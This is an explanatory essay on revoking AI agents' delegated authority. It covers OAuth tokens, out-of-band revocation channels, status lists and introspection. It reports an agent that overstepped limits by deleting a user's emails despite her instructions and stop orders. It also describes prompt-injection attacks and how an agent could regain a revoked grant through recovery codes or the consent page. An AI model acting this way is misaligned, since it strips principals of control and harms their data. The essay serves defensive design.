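# Revoking an AI agent's delegated authority: channels independent of the agent, and behaviour that triggers revocation

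## The people, tokens and checks involved when an agent acts for someone

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that works on a task by operating other software. Each request it makes to that software, such as to search a mailbox, query a database or pay for a flight, is a tool call. The principal is the person who gives the agent its authority and for whom it acts. A mail service or a bank cannot ask the principal about every request, so it relies on authority tokens, which are digital credentials that it accepts as proof that their holder may do certain things for the principal.

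Revocation means permanently ending a token's validity before it expires. A principal may want this because the agent is doing damage, a stranger has gained control of it, or the job is over. The principal needs a way to reach the systems that issue and check tokens without going through the agent, because once something has gone wrong, the agent may not cooperate with a request to give up its authority. Since nobody watches an agent constantly, those systems also need rules about which behaviour should invalidate a token before any human notices it.

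### The OpenClaw inbox case

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence lab, gave OpenClaw access to her main mailbox. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. Yue asked it to suggest what she might archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting anyway. Willison (2026), in *11 posts tagged “openclaw”*, reproduces her account with a description of her screenshot. At 6:00 pm she asked what was going on. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent went on issuing commands, one of them with a comment about looping until everything old was gone. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed the processes there.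 By then the agent had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

The evidence is Yue's own posts and screenshot. Ahmed's Fortune column, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (2026), treats them as genuine and reports that she admitted a "rookie mistake", but PC Gamer (2026) leaves open the possibility that none of it was real. OpenClaw's next release shows that its developers still acted as if the problem was real.

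Two things went wrong, and they are worth keeping apart. The agent lost a restriction, and then the stop orders had no effect.

Yue blamed the first failure on compaction, in which the software replaces a conversation with a summary when it grows too long for the model to take in at once. She believed the summary had dropped her instruction. She was not certain, because she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files and wondered whether she had missed one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, rebuilt the situation with an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, and ran 100 sessions. The agent deleted no emails before compaction. Afterwards, when a scripted message told it to continue but did not authorise any deletion, it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had lost the constraint. This supports Yue's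 explanation but does not prove what happened on her computer.

The second failure seems more mundane. Yue's messages probably reached the model as ordinary text and never triggered the abort function. PC Gamer quoted someone who told Yue on X that the single word "stop" would have aborted the run, and her screenshot shows several variations on the word but never the word alone. In release 2026.2.24, OpenClaw (2026) widened the list of phrases that trigger an abort, adding "stop openclaw" and the exact words "do not do that".

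Throughout those minutes the mail service kept carrying out the agent's commands. Nothing Yue typed was addressed to the mail service.

### From consent to tool call

In an invented example, a traveller has a software travel agent plan her trips. The agent makes two tool calls a second, and is allowed to read her calendar and pay up to $500 per booking. It delegates flights to a flight agent and rooms to a hotel agent, which are also software. The grants of authority from the traveller to the travel agent, and from the travel agent to the other two, form a delegation chain.

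Suppose the travel agent gets its authority through OAuth, the standard that online services commonly use to let a program act in a person's account. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the standards body OpenID Foundation, treats an agent as one more client application in this scheme. It names OAuth's consent procedure as the main way for consumers to grant agents authority. One authorization then works as follows.

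1. The travel agent sends the traveller to the issuer, the server that creates tokens and records which of them are still valid. (OAuth's own term is authorization server.) She logs in there, reads which permissions the agent requests, and consents.
2. The issuer creates an access token, which typically lasts for minutes or hours, and a refresh token, which lasts much longer. The agent receives both.
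3. The agent attaches the access token to a tool call, such as a request for the traveller's appointments in the second week of May.
4. A gateway, the component that stands in front of the tool, checks that the token is genuine, that it has not expired and that it permits this particular call.
5. If the checks succeed, the tool acts. The calendar returns the appointments, or the booking service charges the card.
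6. When the access token expires, the agent sends the refresh token to the issuer and receives a new access token.

The traveller takes part in the first step only. Everything after it can repeat for weeks while she does something else.

A token's scope is the set of actions and resources it permits, together with the limits on them. A fixed label is enough to express permission to read a calendar, but to enforce the $500 limit, the gateway has to read the amount in every payment request and compare it with the grant. The traveller's limit applies to each booking and does not cap the number of bookings. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) observe that the emerging industry protocols for agents standardise only coarse scopes, while research systems bind authority to individual operations.

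A token's lifetime runs from its issue to its expiry, after which the gateway refuses it. A short lifetime limits the damage from a token that nobody remembers to revoke. But South points out that a long task may outlast its first access token. The agent can then use a refresh token to get another, and it can do the same if only its access token is revoked. A traveller who wants to end the agent's authority therefore has to revoke the refresh token as well.

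Most such tokens are bearer tokens, which the gateway accepts from anyone who holds a copy. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional penetration tester, found hundreds of OpenClaw servers exposed to the internet and warned that a misconfigured one lets outsiders read the agent's configuration file, including its API keys, bot tokens and OAuth secrets. A thief who copies a bearer token from such a file can use it from another computer, whether or not the agent is still running.

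An ordinary token may also give the gateway little information about who is acting. South writes that services often cannot distinguish today's agents from their users, and the white paper calls for explicit delegation instead. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed a credential for this purpose that extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, the related standard for proving identity. The user part identifies the human who delegates. The agent part gives the AI system's unique identity and properties. The delegation part lists the permissions and the contexts in which they apply. Cryptographic signatures let a third party verify the whole credential. A booking service could use it to determine that it was dealing with an AI agent, whom the agent was acting for and what the agent was allowed to do.

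This matters for revocation because a service that can tell the travel agent from the traveller can block the agent and keep serving her. If the agent uses her login, the service can only stop it by withdrawing her own access. Agents that operate a browser by clicking and typing are a hard case because, as South notes, they bypass the checks that services apply to programs.

### Four acts that people call stopping

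A person who says "I stopped the agent" may have done any of four things, and they leave different things running.

By itself, telling the agent to stop only adds a sentence to the text that the model reads. The current tool call continues, the process keeps running, the tokens stay valid, and what happens next depends on how the model responds to that sentence.

Cancelling the task is a request to the software that runs the agent. In OpenClaw, the command "/stop" aborts the current run, according to the project's command reference, *Slash commands*, but it does not necessarily end what the run has started. For background processes, OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* advises the user to ask the agent to kill them, so this step depends on the agent. The same command behaves differently in Hermes Agent, a comparable program, where "/stop" kills all running background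 processes, according to Nous Research's *Slash Commands Reference*. Cancellation also does not reliably reach agents further down a delegation chain. Zhou and Zhang point out that a delegated agent can continue after its parent has changed plans, and that an automatic retry can repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown. The traveller might cancel the travel agent's task and still find that the hotel agent has booked a room, and her tokens would remain valid.

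Ending the process, as Yue did at her Mac mini, halts the program on that machine. It does not halt agents on other machines, recall requests that an outside service has already accepted, or affect the tokens or any copies of them. The program may also continue its work when it is started again. The notes to OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* (2026) list as an improvement that eligible interrupted tasks resume after a restart, which helps after a power cut but could restart work that an emergency stop was meant to end.

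Revoking a token, through an interface the issuer provides, changes the issuer's record of which tokens are valid. The agent can keep running, planning, writing text, attempting calls and using any other token it still has, but a gateway with up-to-date revocation information will refuse calls that depend on the revoked token. Revocation does not undo completed actions, so a card payment that went through at noon still stands if the traveller revokes the token at 12:01.

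Yue tried the first of these acts for three minutes, then ran to do the third. If she had been able to make the mail service reject the agent's credential, she could in principle have done it from her phone, and the deletions would have stopped once the change reached the servers that check the credential.

### Why a stop order sent through the agent can fail

An out-of-band channel is a path from the principal to the issuer or the gateway that does not pass through the agent or anything it controls. For example, the traveller can open the issuer's website on her phone and withdraw the grant there. A stop order typed into the agent's chat is not out-of-band, because it travels over the agent's own connection. OpenClaw's abort phrases are not out-of-band either. The software recognises them as commands, so stopping does not depend on how the model responds, but the message still has to arrive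 through the chat connection and reach the program that runs the agent.

A stop order may arrive while the agent is busy. OpenClaw's *Steering queue* describes how the current version handles messages that arrive during a run. When the model requests a batch of tool calls, the software executes the whole batch without interrupting any call, and only then adds waiting messages to the text for the model's next step. The delay is short if each call takes half a second, but if one call starts a script that loops through a mailbox, the stop order waits for the script to finish. Users can also choose a setting that holds messages until the whole run has finished, which is too late for a stop order, or one that aborts the run when a new message arrives. The February version may have behaved differently.

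An attacker may have misled the agent. Language models read instructions and data as the same kind of text, so an attacker can hide instructions in material the agent will process, which is called prompt injection. Krebs on Security recounts an attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant. On 28 January 2026 the attacker filed a problem report whose title contained an instruction to install a package. An AI session that sorted such reports processed it, and after further steps thousands of computers had a rogue copy of OpenClaw with full system access. An agent following planted instructions may give the principal's order no special weight. O'Reilly warned that an attacker who controls the agent's interface can also filter and rewrite what the human sees. The traveller could then read that her agent had stopped while it was still booking.

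Finally, the agent may receive the order intact and not comply. Wang and colleagues reran their 100 sessions from the same summaries and mailboxes, with the user's constraint repeated in the first message after compaction. The agent still deleted emails without approval in 13 sessions. These figures come from one model and concern a standing restriction, so they do not measure how often agents ignore an urgent "stop", but they do show that delivering an instruction does not guarantee compliance. After the deletions, Yue's agent apologised and reported that it had saved her requirement to its memory as a hard rule. The same model may still fail to follow that rule, whereas a gateway that no longer accepts the token will refuse the next delete command whatever the model does.

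## What makes a revocation channel independent of the agent

Yue's phone was a separate device with its own connection, but it did not help her because everything she typed on it went to the program on her Mac mini. Whether a channel is out-of-band depends on every component that the order relies on to reach the issuer or the gateway, not just the principal's device.

### A dependency test

To test whether a channel is independent, the principal lists what the channel needs: a device, a network, a login session, a second factor (a proof of identity on top of the password, such as a code or a physical key), software, and an operator who carries out the request. For each item, the principal asks whether the agent can use, block or imitate it. The answers depend on the agent's access, however well it has behaved so far, because an attacker who takes control of the agent gets the same access.

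| The channel needs | The agent can use it if it | The agent can block it if it | The agent can imitate it if it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A device | runs on the device or controls it remotely | can lock it or shut it down | can draw a false screen on it |
| A network | has a connection to it | can change the router's settings | can redirect the issuer's address to a false page |
| A login session | drives the browser where the principal is logged in | can log her out or change her password | can copy the session's cookie to another computer |
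| A second factor | can read the codes that she receives | can delete the codes or use up the permitted attempts | can register a factor of its own |
| Software | can operate the app or page | can remove or reconfigure it | can report a revocation that never happened |
| An operator | holds the operator's credentials | can intercept the request | can write or call in her name |

An agent's ability to block the revocation channel matters most at the moment of revocation, because the agent can stop the order from arriving. Being able to use the channel does little harm at that moment, since the agent could only revoke its own access, but it could later use the same login to restore its authority.

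An agent could block revocation by locking the principal out of their account, a risk that is easy to overlook. To stop guessing, *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the digital identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires a service to disable a password or code generator after at most 100 failed attempts in a row. An agent that entered two wrong codes a second would reach a limit of 100 in 50 seconds and lock the principal out, unless the service slowed it down.

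A stop command sent by chat fails on most rows of the table. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) analyses the February 2026 version of OpenClaw, in which the module that receives the user's messages runs on the agent's own host. If the host freezes, or the agent changes that module's settings, the command doesn't reach the agent.

The issuer's settings page is not independent of the agent if the principal opens it in a browser the agent controls, even though the issuer hosts the page. The page and the agent then share a device, a session and software. NIST accepts a second channel as out-of-band even when it ends on the same device as the first, provided that the device leaks nothing between them without the person's participation. An agent that can read the screen and click breaks that condition. The same page on the principal's phone would meet it if the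 agent has no access to the phone.

A similar doubt applies to the wallet in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026). The user controls the wallet, which holds her keys, and agents can only instruct it to communicate with the parties to a transaction. It runs in her browser, outside the text that the model reads, so it is separate from agents that run elsewhere, but perhaps not from one that clicks and types in the same browser. The paper lists manipulation of the user interface as a remaining risk and proposes requiring confirmation through an out-of-band second factor before any change to the wallet's policy.

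A phone app is better because it uses a separate device, mobile connection and session. It fails if the agent can operate the phone remotely, if logging in depends on a mailbox the agent can read, or if the principal loses the phone.

An administrator's console lets a second person revoke the agent's authority, and that person may be awake when the principal is not. Its independence from the agent depends on where the administrator's credentials are stored. Ganesan (2026) observes in *Agent Authenticator* that coding agents inherit the credentials they find in a developer's environment, such as SSH keys and cloud profiles. An administrator who runs an agent on the same workstation they use to open the console has probably given that agent access to the console too.

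A principal can revoke an agent's authority by telephone without her computer or login session, and she can call from a borrowed phone. The weak point is that a human or automated operator has to decide whether the caller is genuine. A familiar voice is poor evidence of identity because software can now copy voices, and NIST forbids voice comparison as a biometric check.

### How access to email or text messages defeats a separate phone

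Suppose the traveller manages her grants through an app on her phone, which the travel agent cannot touch, but lets the agent sort her mail. An attacker has planted instructions in one of the messages. She revokes the grant, and then:

1. The agent opens the issuer's login page in its own browser and reports a forgotten password.
2. The issuer emails a recovery code to the traveller.
3. The agent reads the code, sets a new password and deletes the email.
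4. It logs in as the traveller, consents to a new grant for itself and ends the session on her phone.

This works if the issuer accepts an emailed code alone for account recovery. NIST bars email for out-of-band authentication but lets services send account recovery codes by email or text message. The attacker does not need to break into anything if the agent already has mailbox access, which is common. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) notes that OpenClaw agents often need to load credentials for email services, cloud services and local tools.

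Text messages may be no safer. Many people sync their texts to a computer, where an agent with access to the messaging program can read them. A thief can also take over the phone number. The Star's *What does a bank’s ‘kill switch’ kill?* (2024) reports on a customer of the Singapore bank POSB who lost control of his number after someone moved his eSIM, a digital SIM card, to another phone. Because of such risks, NIST restricts authentication over the telephone network and advises services to check for recent SIM changes and number transfers before sending a code.

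An agent with access to the owner's mailbox can also delete the notice that a credential was revoked. When someone revokes an exposed token on GitHub, which hosts software code, GitHub emails the owner at her primary address (*Credential Revocation API to revoke exposed PATs is now generally available*, 2025). NIST requires services to support at least two notification addresses and to send notices of events such as account recovery to all of them, though usually not to postal addresses. This helps only if there is at least one address the agent cannot read. NIST also allows account recovery with a long random code that the user prints and keeps offline, where the agent cannot reach it.

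### Who may revoke, and with what proof

The principal may revoke the agent's authority because it came from her, but the issuer still has to decide how much proof to require that the caller is the principal. NIST requires little when a person reports a lost or stolen authenticator (the password, key or device that proves who she is). She needs only one factor, either a password or a physical device, and the service may instead act after verifying only a contact address.

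GitHub goes further and accepts the token itself as proof. Anyone can submit a token without logging in, and GitHub revokes it if it is valid. GitHub (2026) extended this from personal access tokens to OAuth app tokens and GitHub App refresh tokens. GitHub's *Revocation* explains that the interface is for credentials that the caller does not own and may have found exposed. This seems sound, because someone who holds a bearer token could already do worse with it than revoke it. But the interface suits the finder of a leaked token better than the principal, who usually never sees the token. If revocation had required the token, Yue would have had to fetch it from the Mac mini. A principal's channel should let her pick the agent or the grant from a list.

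An employer's administrator may also revoke the authority of an employee's agent. In Subramanian and Sengupta's proposal, a coordinating agent may revoke the tokens it has issued to its helpers, and the user can revoke the coordinator's token as an "emergency stop". *Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that revocation, whoever carries it out, should leave the user's own account intact and stop any pending automated execution.

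### How easy revocation should be

The legal rule is that withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, but there is also a practical argument for making revocation easier than granting. The principal can put off granting authority until she finds her security key. If she also needs the key to revoke it in an emergency, the travel agent makes 120 tool calls for every minute she spends looking. NIST judges that failing to invalidate a compromised authenticator usually does more damage than invalidating one by mistake.

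One argument against making agents easy to stop is that people will stop agents that are not theirs. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers tried to manipulate AI agents on the chat service Discord. One researcher took the display name of an agent's owner. In the channel where the agent had already dealt with the researcher, it noticed that the user ID had not changed and refused to comply. In a new private channel, it accepted the researcher as its owner and followed instructions to shut down, delete its files and reassign administrative access.

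A rival agent can do the same kind of damage. In another of the experiments, an outsider persuaded an agent to keep a "constitution" in a document that the outsider could edit. The outsider then added a holiday on which the agent was to make other agents shut down, and the agent tried to do so. These attacks went through chat and did not involve tokens, so they do not measure how often strangers would abuse a revocation page. But they show that an agent can become the attacker, and an agent could file false revocation requests much faster than a person.

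NIST's judgement also applies only partly to agents. If a service disables someone's password by mistake, that person can usually log in another way, but an agent that loses its authority halfway through booking a trip may leave the flight paid for and no hotel booked.

Much of this conflict goes away if suspending authority is easy and only restoring it requires strong proof. Singapore's banks have handled customers' accounts this way since they and regulators agreed on an emergency "kill switch". MAS and ABS (2022), the country's financial regulator and its banking association, announced the switch for customers who suspect that someone has compromised their accounts. An HSBC customer calls a number and enters an identity, account or card number, then a telephone PIN, though customers without a PIN can skip that step. To regain access, the customer has to visit a branch with an identity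 card or passport. Bank of China also takes the suspension through an automated phone system, and only its staff can lift it, after verifying the customer's instructions. Citibank's *Kill Switch* is available through an app, a website and a hotline, so a customer who loses one channel can still use the others, and staff authenticate the customer before restoring access.

An issuer could require one factor to suspend an agent's tokens and two to restore them, with at least one of the two out of the agent's reach. A stranger could then interrupt the traveller's bookings but could not permanently end the grant. The traveller could restore the tokens in minutes if she had her security key with her, whereas having to visit a branch would be too slow for most agents' work. Repeated false suspensions would still be a nuisance, so the issuer might ask for more proof after the second or third.

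### Keeping the agent from restoring its own grant

Requiring strong proof to restore revoked authority does not help if the agent can supply that proof. For example, when a gateway refuses its calls, an agent that operates a browser can open the issuer's consent page and, if the principal is still logged in, renew consent by clicking "Allow". The issuer then records consent that no human gave.

An issuer can close this route by requiring an act that software on the computer cannot perform. NIST calls this property authentication intent. The person has to respond explicitly to each request, for instance by pushing a button on a physical key, and the authenticator itself has to establish that she did. This is meant to make it harder for malicious software on the computer to use her credentials without her knowledge, and an agent at the consent page poses much the same risk.

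The agent might also repeatedly ask the principal to restore its authority. NIST describes "authentication fatigue" attacks, in which an attacker sends so many approval requests that the user accepts one to make them stop. NIST's guidelines no longer allow approval by a tap alone and require the user to carry a code from one channel to the other. A suspended agent should probably not be able to send restoration requests. The principal can start the restoration when she wants it.

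An agent can also regain access through a second credential. Revoking its OAuth grant does not disable other credentials it may have, such as a password saved in the browser, a key in a configuration file, or a personal access token from an earlier project. Ganesan cites an Astrix Security analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for that purpose. The analysis found that 53% relied on static keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth.

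NIST recommends that a service reactivate a suspended authenticator after the user logs in with a different one that is still valid. This rule was written for human users, and an agent that knows the saved password meets its condition. For agents, the rule should also require that the authenticator used for restoration be one the agent has never been able to use.

In Ganesan's design, a separate program controls the agent's keys, which are stored in secure hardware. A credential does not work until a human has used a passkey (a cryptographic key unlocked with a gesture such as a fingerprint) to sign a mandate, which states what the agent may do. The agent cannot give itself a new mandate, and requests to approve risky actions go to the human's own device. Ganesan has not built or measured a full version. The design does not cover an adversary with administrator rights on the developer's machine,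 so it would not protect against an agent with those rights.

### When the principal cannot revoke

So far we have assumed that the principal has noticed the problem and is trying to revoke the agent's authority. But she may be asleep, ill or unaware of what the agent is doing, and then she won't send a revocation order, however independent the channel is.

Bucci, Caballero and Karp make this central to their argument in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, an editor's draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, which is an industry body that works on digital identity standards. They introduce the term "subject agency state" for the degree to which the person who granted the authority can still authorise, redirect, revoke or confirm what the agent does.

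Bucci and colleagues start from the premise that a grant is justified only under certain conditions, including the principal's ability to stand behind it. Out-of-band revocation works well when a condition changes at a definite moment and an institution records the change, as when an employee leaves a company. But a person's capacity may fade over months, with good days in between. No single event then prompts anyone to revoke, and the person who would have to start the revocation is losing the ability to do so. Meanwhile, the token still passes every validity check. Bucci and colleagues conclude that the system should assess the principal's state at the time of each action and refuse if it cannot confirm that the authority is current, unless the designers have justified continuing, for example for emergency access.

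The draft distinguishes five states. In the normal state, the principal's current instructions apply. If she is temporarily unavailable, because she is asleep or travelling, her earlier instructions still apply. If she is impaired, the agent may do only what she approved in advance for that situation, and the system holds back new instructions. If she is unresponsive, authority passes to someone she has designated. Permanent incapacity requires a formal assessment and brings into effect a legal instrument such as a durable power of attorney.

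The diagnosis is convincing, but the remedy is less so because the system would have to infer the state from her presence, responsiveness and usual patterns of behaviour, and would sometimes be wrong. Bucci and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question who has the authority to make this judgement. They point to a demonstration in April 2026 but give no error rates.

If the system mistakenly judges the principal impaired and holds back her new instructions, it might also hold back an order to stop. Revocation should be exempt because it can only reduce what the agent may do. An impaired principal might then cut off an agent that pays for her care, but suspending the agent's authority, with a later review by someone she trusts, would limit that harm.

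The five states also barely cover ordinary inattention. A principal who is awake, well and unaware that her agent is deleting her mail counts as normal. While she sleeps, her earlier instructions remain in force under the draft, and in eight hours the travel agent can make 57,600 tool calls. These cases call for automatic triggers and for notices that do not pass through the agent.

A principal's incapacity also does not reliably protect them from what the agent does in the meantime. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites Drew v Nunn, an 1879 English case in which a man's insanity ended his agent's actual authority, but a trader who had no notice of the insanity could still hold him to the agent's dealings.

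### Co-revokers and grants that lapse

One answer is to name a co-revoker, a second person who may suspend the agent. NIST's account recovery guidance is similar. It lets users nominate trusted associates to receive recovery codes, and recommends reminding users annually to review the list. A co-revoker needs less power than those associates. If the traveller's brother can suspend her agent but cannot restore it, instruct it or log in as her, a mistake by him only interrupts the agent's work. He can also act without anyone first deciding whether she is incapacitated, which avoids the question that Bucci and colleagues leave open.

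The arrangement can also fail if the brother is as unaware as she is, or if they fall out. An agent with access to her mailbox could email him in her name to say that all is well, so the two should agree that he will suspend its authority first and then telephone her to check.

The other answer is a grant that lapses unless the principal renews it. This works without anyone noticing a problem, but it matters who can renew the grant. Subramanian and Sengupta suggest tokens that last perhaps five minutes, which the agent must keep refreshing, so that a revocation takes effect soon. But if the principal is in hospital and has revoked nothing, every refresh succeeds. Bucci and colleagues similarly point out that refreshing a token at 3 am does not renew a mission that somebody authorised at 9 am. For a lapse to help an incapacitated principal, the grant itself has to end, and only a human may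 extend it. Likewise, a heartbeat, a regular signal that keeps the authority in force, helps only if it comes from the principal.

People who must renew an agent's authority often start approving renewals without reading them. Expiry can also do harm when it works as intended, since an agent that orders someone's medicine would stop if she became too ill to renew its authority. For essential payments, a separate narrow grant with a longer term and a co-revoker (a second person who can revoke it) seems better than one broad grant that continues or stops as a whole. For most other work, expiry after days or weeks is a sensible backup to a co-revoker who can act within minutes.

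### A revocation drill

A principal can test her revocation channel before she needs it. She creates a test grant that permits one harmless action, such as reading an empty calendar, has the agent repeat that action every five seconds, and revokes the grant through the channel. She can then see in the calendar's log when the refusals begin.

In the first run, she acts as if she can't reach the agent's host. She doesn't use chat or remote login to that machine, but she leaves it running and online, because switching it off would stop the calls and she couldn't tell whether the revocation had worked. Then she revokes the grant from her phone.

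In the second run, she pretends to have lost her main device. She creates a new test grant, puts her phone in a drawer and tries to revoke the grant from a borrowed phone or a landline, using only what she would still have if her phone had been stolen. She may discover that her second factor, the hotline's number and her password manager were all on the phone. NIST advises services to encourage users to have at least two separate means of authentication, and this run shows whether she does.

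For both runs she records when she started, when the issuer accepted her proof, when it confirmed the revocation and when a call was first refused. She also notes which steps failed, where the notices went and whether the agent could read them. Afterwards she has the agent try to regain access through the consent page and with every other credential it has. She then restores the grant herself and times how long that takes. If the second run takes 20 minutes, a travel agent running at full speed could make 2,400 calls in that time.

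The drill should cover every path by which money or data can leave. In the POSB case, the thief moved money into an electronic wallet through Giro, a direct-debit service that the bank's kill switch did not cover. The Star found it unclear whether the bank had explained this exclusion to the customer. Listing the agent's accounts and standing payment arrangements, and making one test call for each, would reveal such a gap beforehand. The principal should repeat the drill when she replaces her phone or gives the agent access to another account, especially her mailbox.

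## How a token is made invalid

In the revocation drill, the traveller notes when the issuer confirms the revocation and when the calendar first rejects a call. The two times can differ because the issuer and the gateway are separate systems. The issuer can update its record immediately, but the gateway keeps accepting the token until it receives the update or the token expires, unless something between the agent and the gateway blocks the calls.

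### Why an offline check cannot detect revocation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes two styles of access token. A handle is a string that points to a record at the issuer. The gateway has to send the handle to the issuer to find out what it permits, so the handle stops working once the issuer deletes the record. A self-contained token typically records whom the agent acts for, what the agent may do and when the token expires. The issuer digitally signs all of this, so a gateway that has the issuer's public key can check the token without contacting anyone.

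Offline checking is fast and works even when the issuer is down, but the result depends only on the token, the key and the time. If the traveller revokes the token at 12:01, only the issuer's record changes, so the gateway keeps accepting the token until it expires. The issuer could retire its signing key, but that would invalidate every other token signed with it, and the gateway would still have to receive the update.

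Subramanian and Sengupta say that revoking purely offline tokens is extremely hard or even impossible. It does seem impossible if the gateway receives nothing from outside while the token is valid. Practical designs therefore send the gateway fresh information, put a switch in front of it or make tokens expire quickly.

### The standard revocation request comes from the agent's side

RFC 7009, by Lodderstedt and colleagues, defines OAuth's standard revocation request. The client, OAuth's term for the program that obtained the token, sends the request. Here the client is the travel agent's software.

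1. The client sends the issuer the token it wants to revoke, together with its own credentials.
2. The issuer checks the credentials and checks that it issued the token to this client. If either check fails, it refuses the request.
3. The issuer invalidates the token. The standard requires issuers to support this for refresh tokens and recommends it for access tokens. An issuer that supports both should respond to the revocation of a refresh token by also invalidating the access tokens from the same grant.
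4. The issuer replies with a success code.

The success code does not prove that a working token was revoked, because the issuer also sends it when the submitted token was already invalid. A client that sent a garbled token could receive a success code while the real token still worked.

The traveller cannot use this procedure by herself. The agent's software holds the token and the client's credentials, and the issuer refuses a request from any other client. She would have to get that software to send the request, which an out-of-band channel is supposed to make unnecessary. If a company hosts the travel agent, a "disconnect" button on its website might send the request from a server that the agent cannot touch, but on a computer like Yue's Mac mini, the client and the agent run on the same machine.

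Lodderstedt and colleagues wanted the standard to let programs clean up after a user logs out or uninstalls them, so this is not a defect. They write that the specification does not generally aim to counter token theft or abuse. They add that users may revoke grants by other means, but they do not define those means. The settings page that the traveller opens on her phone is therefore the issuer's own product, and RFC 7009 does not require the issuer to offer such a page.

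### What Global Token Revocation would add

*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), a draft by an employee of the identity management software company Okta, proposes an endpoint for revocation requests that come from outside the client. The caller is typically a security monitoring tool or an identity provider, the system through which an organisation's staff log in. The caller identifies a user, for instance by email address, and needs no token. The issuer must then revoke all of that user's active refresh tokens and make the user log in again before it issues new ones. It should also invalidate the user's access tokens, but this is optional because the issuer may have no way to reach gateways that check tokens offline.

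Because this request is so powerful, the issuer needs good proof of who is sending it. The draft recommends a signed statement that is valid for about five minutes, names the endpoint's exact address, and carries a unique number so that the issuer can reject a second copy.

The issuer's success reply means only that revocation has begun. Version 06, from February 2026, adds an optional notice that the issuer sends once it has revoked all the tokens and the login requirement is in force. An administrator who needs to know that access has ended should wait for that notice.

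The request works without the cooperation of the agent or its software, but it applies to a whole user. Parecki expects it to log the user out of all devices, so the traveller's own mail and calendar apps would stop along with the agent. She is also not expected to send the request herself. An employee could ask an administrator to send it, but a private individual would need a provider that offered a button for it. Requiring a new login protects her only if the agent cannot complete it, and an agent that reads her recovery emails might be able to. If the agent has its own account, a request that names the traveller may not affect it.

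This endpoint may not be available in practice. Parecki's draft expired in August 2026 with no later version listed, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, never endorsed it.

### Querying the issuer at each use

After the issuer records a revocation, a gateway can find out most directly by querying the issuer. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (RFC 7662; Richer, 2015) standardised this query, which works for both handles and self-contained tokens. The gateway sends the token and its own credentials. The issuer checks the token's signature and expiry time, and whether the token has been revoked and is valid at that gateway. It then replies whether the token is active. If it is, the reply can include the scope, expiry time, client and user.

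The issuer gives no reason with a negative reply, so that outsiders learn little about its records. It sends the same reply for a token that never existed, a token that the traveller revoked a second ago, and a token that this gateway has no right to query. A refusal in the gateway's log therefore does not prove that the revocation caused it.

If the gateway queries the issuer for every call, a revoked token fails on the next call. But ten thousand agents each making two calls a second would generate 20,000 queries a second, and every call would have to wait for a reply. Subramanian and Sengupta consider the extra delay acceptable in most cases. Many operators will still want to cache the replies, storing them for reuse in later calls.

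Richer permits caching but warns that a revoked token keeps working as long as the gateway uses a cached reply. The gateway must not keep a reply beyond the token's expiry, which is the only fixed limit. The token in his sample reply lasts 6,000 seconds, so a gateway that kept the reply until expiry could accept the token for up to 100 minutes after its revocation. He notes that highly sensitive environments can turn caching off. A booking service could sensibly query the issuer for every payment and reuse replies for a minute when the agent is only searching for flights.

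During an outage at the issuer, a gateway must either refuse or accept tokens it cannot check. Refusing them stops all agents, including those that nobody wanted to stop. But if the gateway accepts them, an attacker can keep using a revoked token by flooding the issuer with traffic. Refusal seems the better default for payments and deletions.

### Publishing a status list

An issuer can avoid most of these queries by publishing the status of all its tokens in one file. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) specifies how to do this. The issuer assigns each new token a position in a long list of bits, and writes that position and a reference to the list into the token. To revoke the token, the issuer changes the bits at that position, signs the new list and publishes it. A gateway downloads the list, checks the signature and reads the bits for the token an agent presents.

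At one bit per token, the file takes up 125 kilobytes for a million tokens before compression. One bit can only distinguish valid from invalid, so an issuer that also wants to mark tokens as suspended needs at least two bits per token, which doubles the size. Another company can distribute the list, so gateways can keep checking tokens while the issuer is unreachable. The list also gives more privacy than introspection, which shows the issuer every token that a gateway checks. Downloading a list that covers thousands of tokens does not reveal which one the gateway is checking.

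A gateway's copy of the list does not show revocations made after it was downloaded. If a gateway downloads the list at 12:00 and again at 12:15, a token that the traveller revokes at 12:01 can work there for another 14 minutes. As the token's holder, the agent may also fetch the list. A gateway should check the age of a list from the agent before accepting it, since an old list still has a genuine signature.

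Looker and colleagues' draft is the most recent standards work on checking for revoked tokens to near completion. By November 2026, it was with the editors who prepare IETF standards for publication. Parecki points to it as a way to revoke self-contained access tokens.

A cryptographic accumulator replaces the list with a single number. In one well-known construction, the issuer assigns a different prime number to each valid token. It then raises a public number *g* to the product of these primes, divides the result by a very large modulus that outsiders cannot factor, and keeps the remainder. If there are three tokens, with the primes 3, 5 and 7, the issuer raises *g* to the power 105.

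- The issuer publishes *g*¹⁰⁵, because 3 × 5 × 7 = 105.
- The token with the prime 5 comes with a "witness", *g*²¹. The gateway raises it to the fifth power, gets *g*¹⁰⁵ and accepts the token.
- To revoke that token, the issuer publishes *g*²¹ instead, because 3 × 7 = 21. The old witness still yields *g*¹⁰⁵, which no longer matches. As far as anyone knows, the agent cannot compute a new witness without factoring the modulus.

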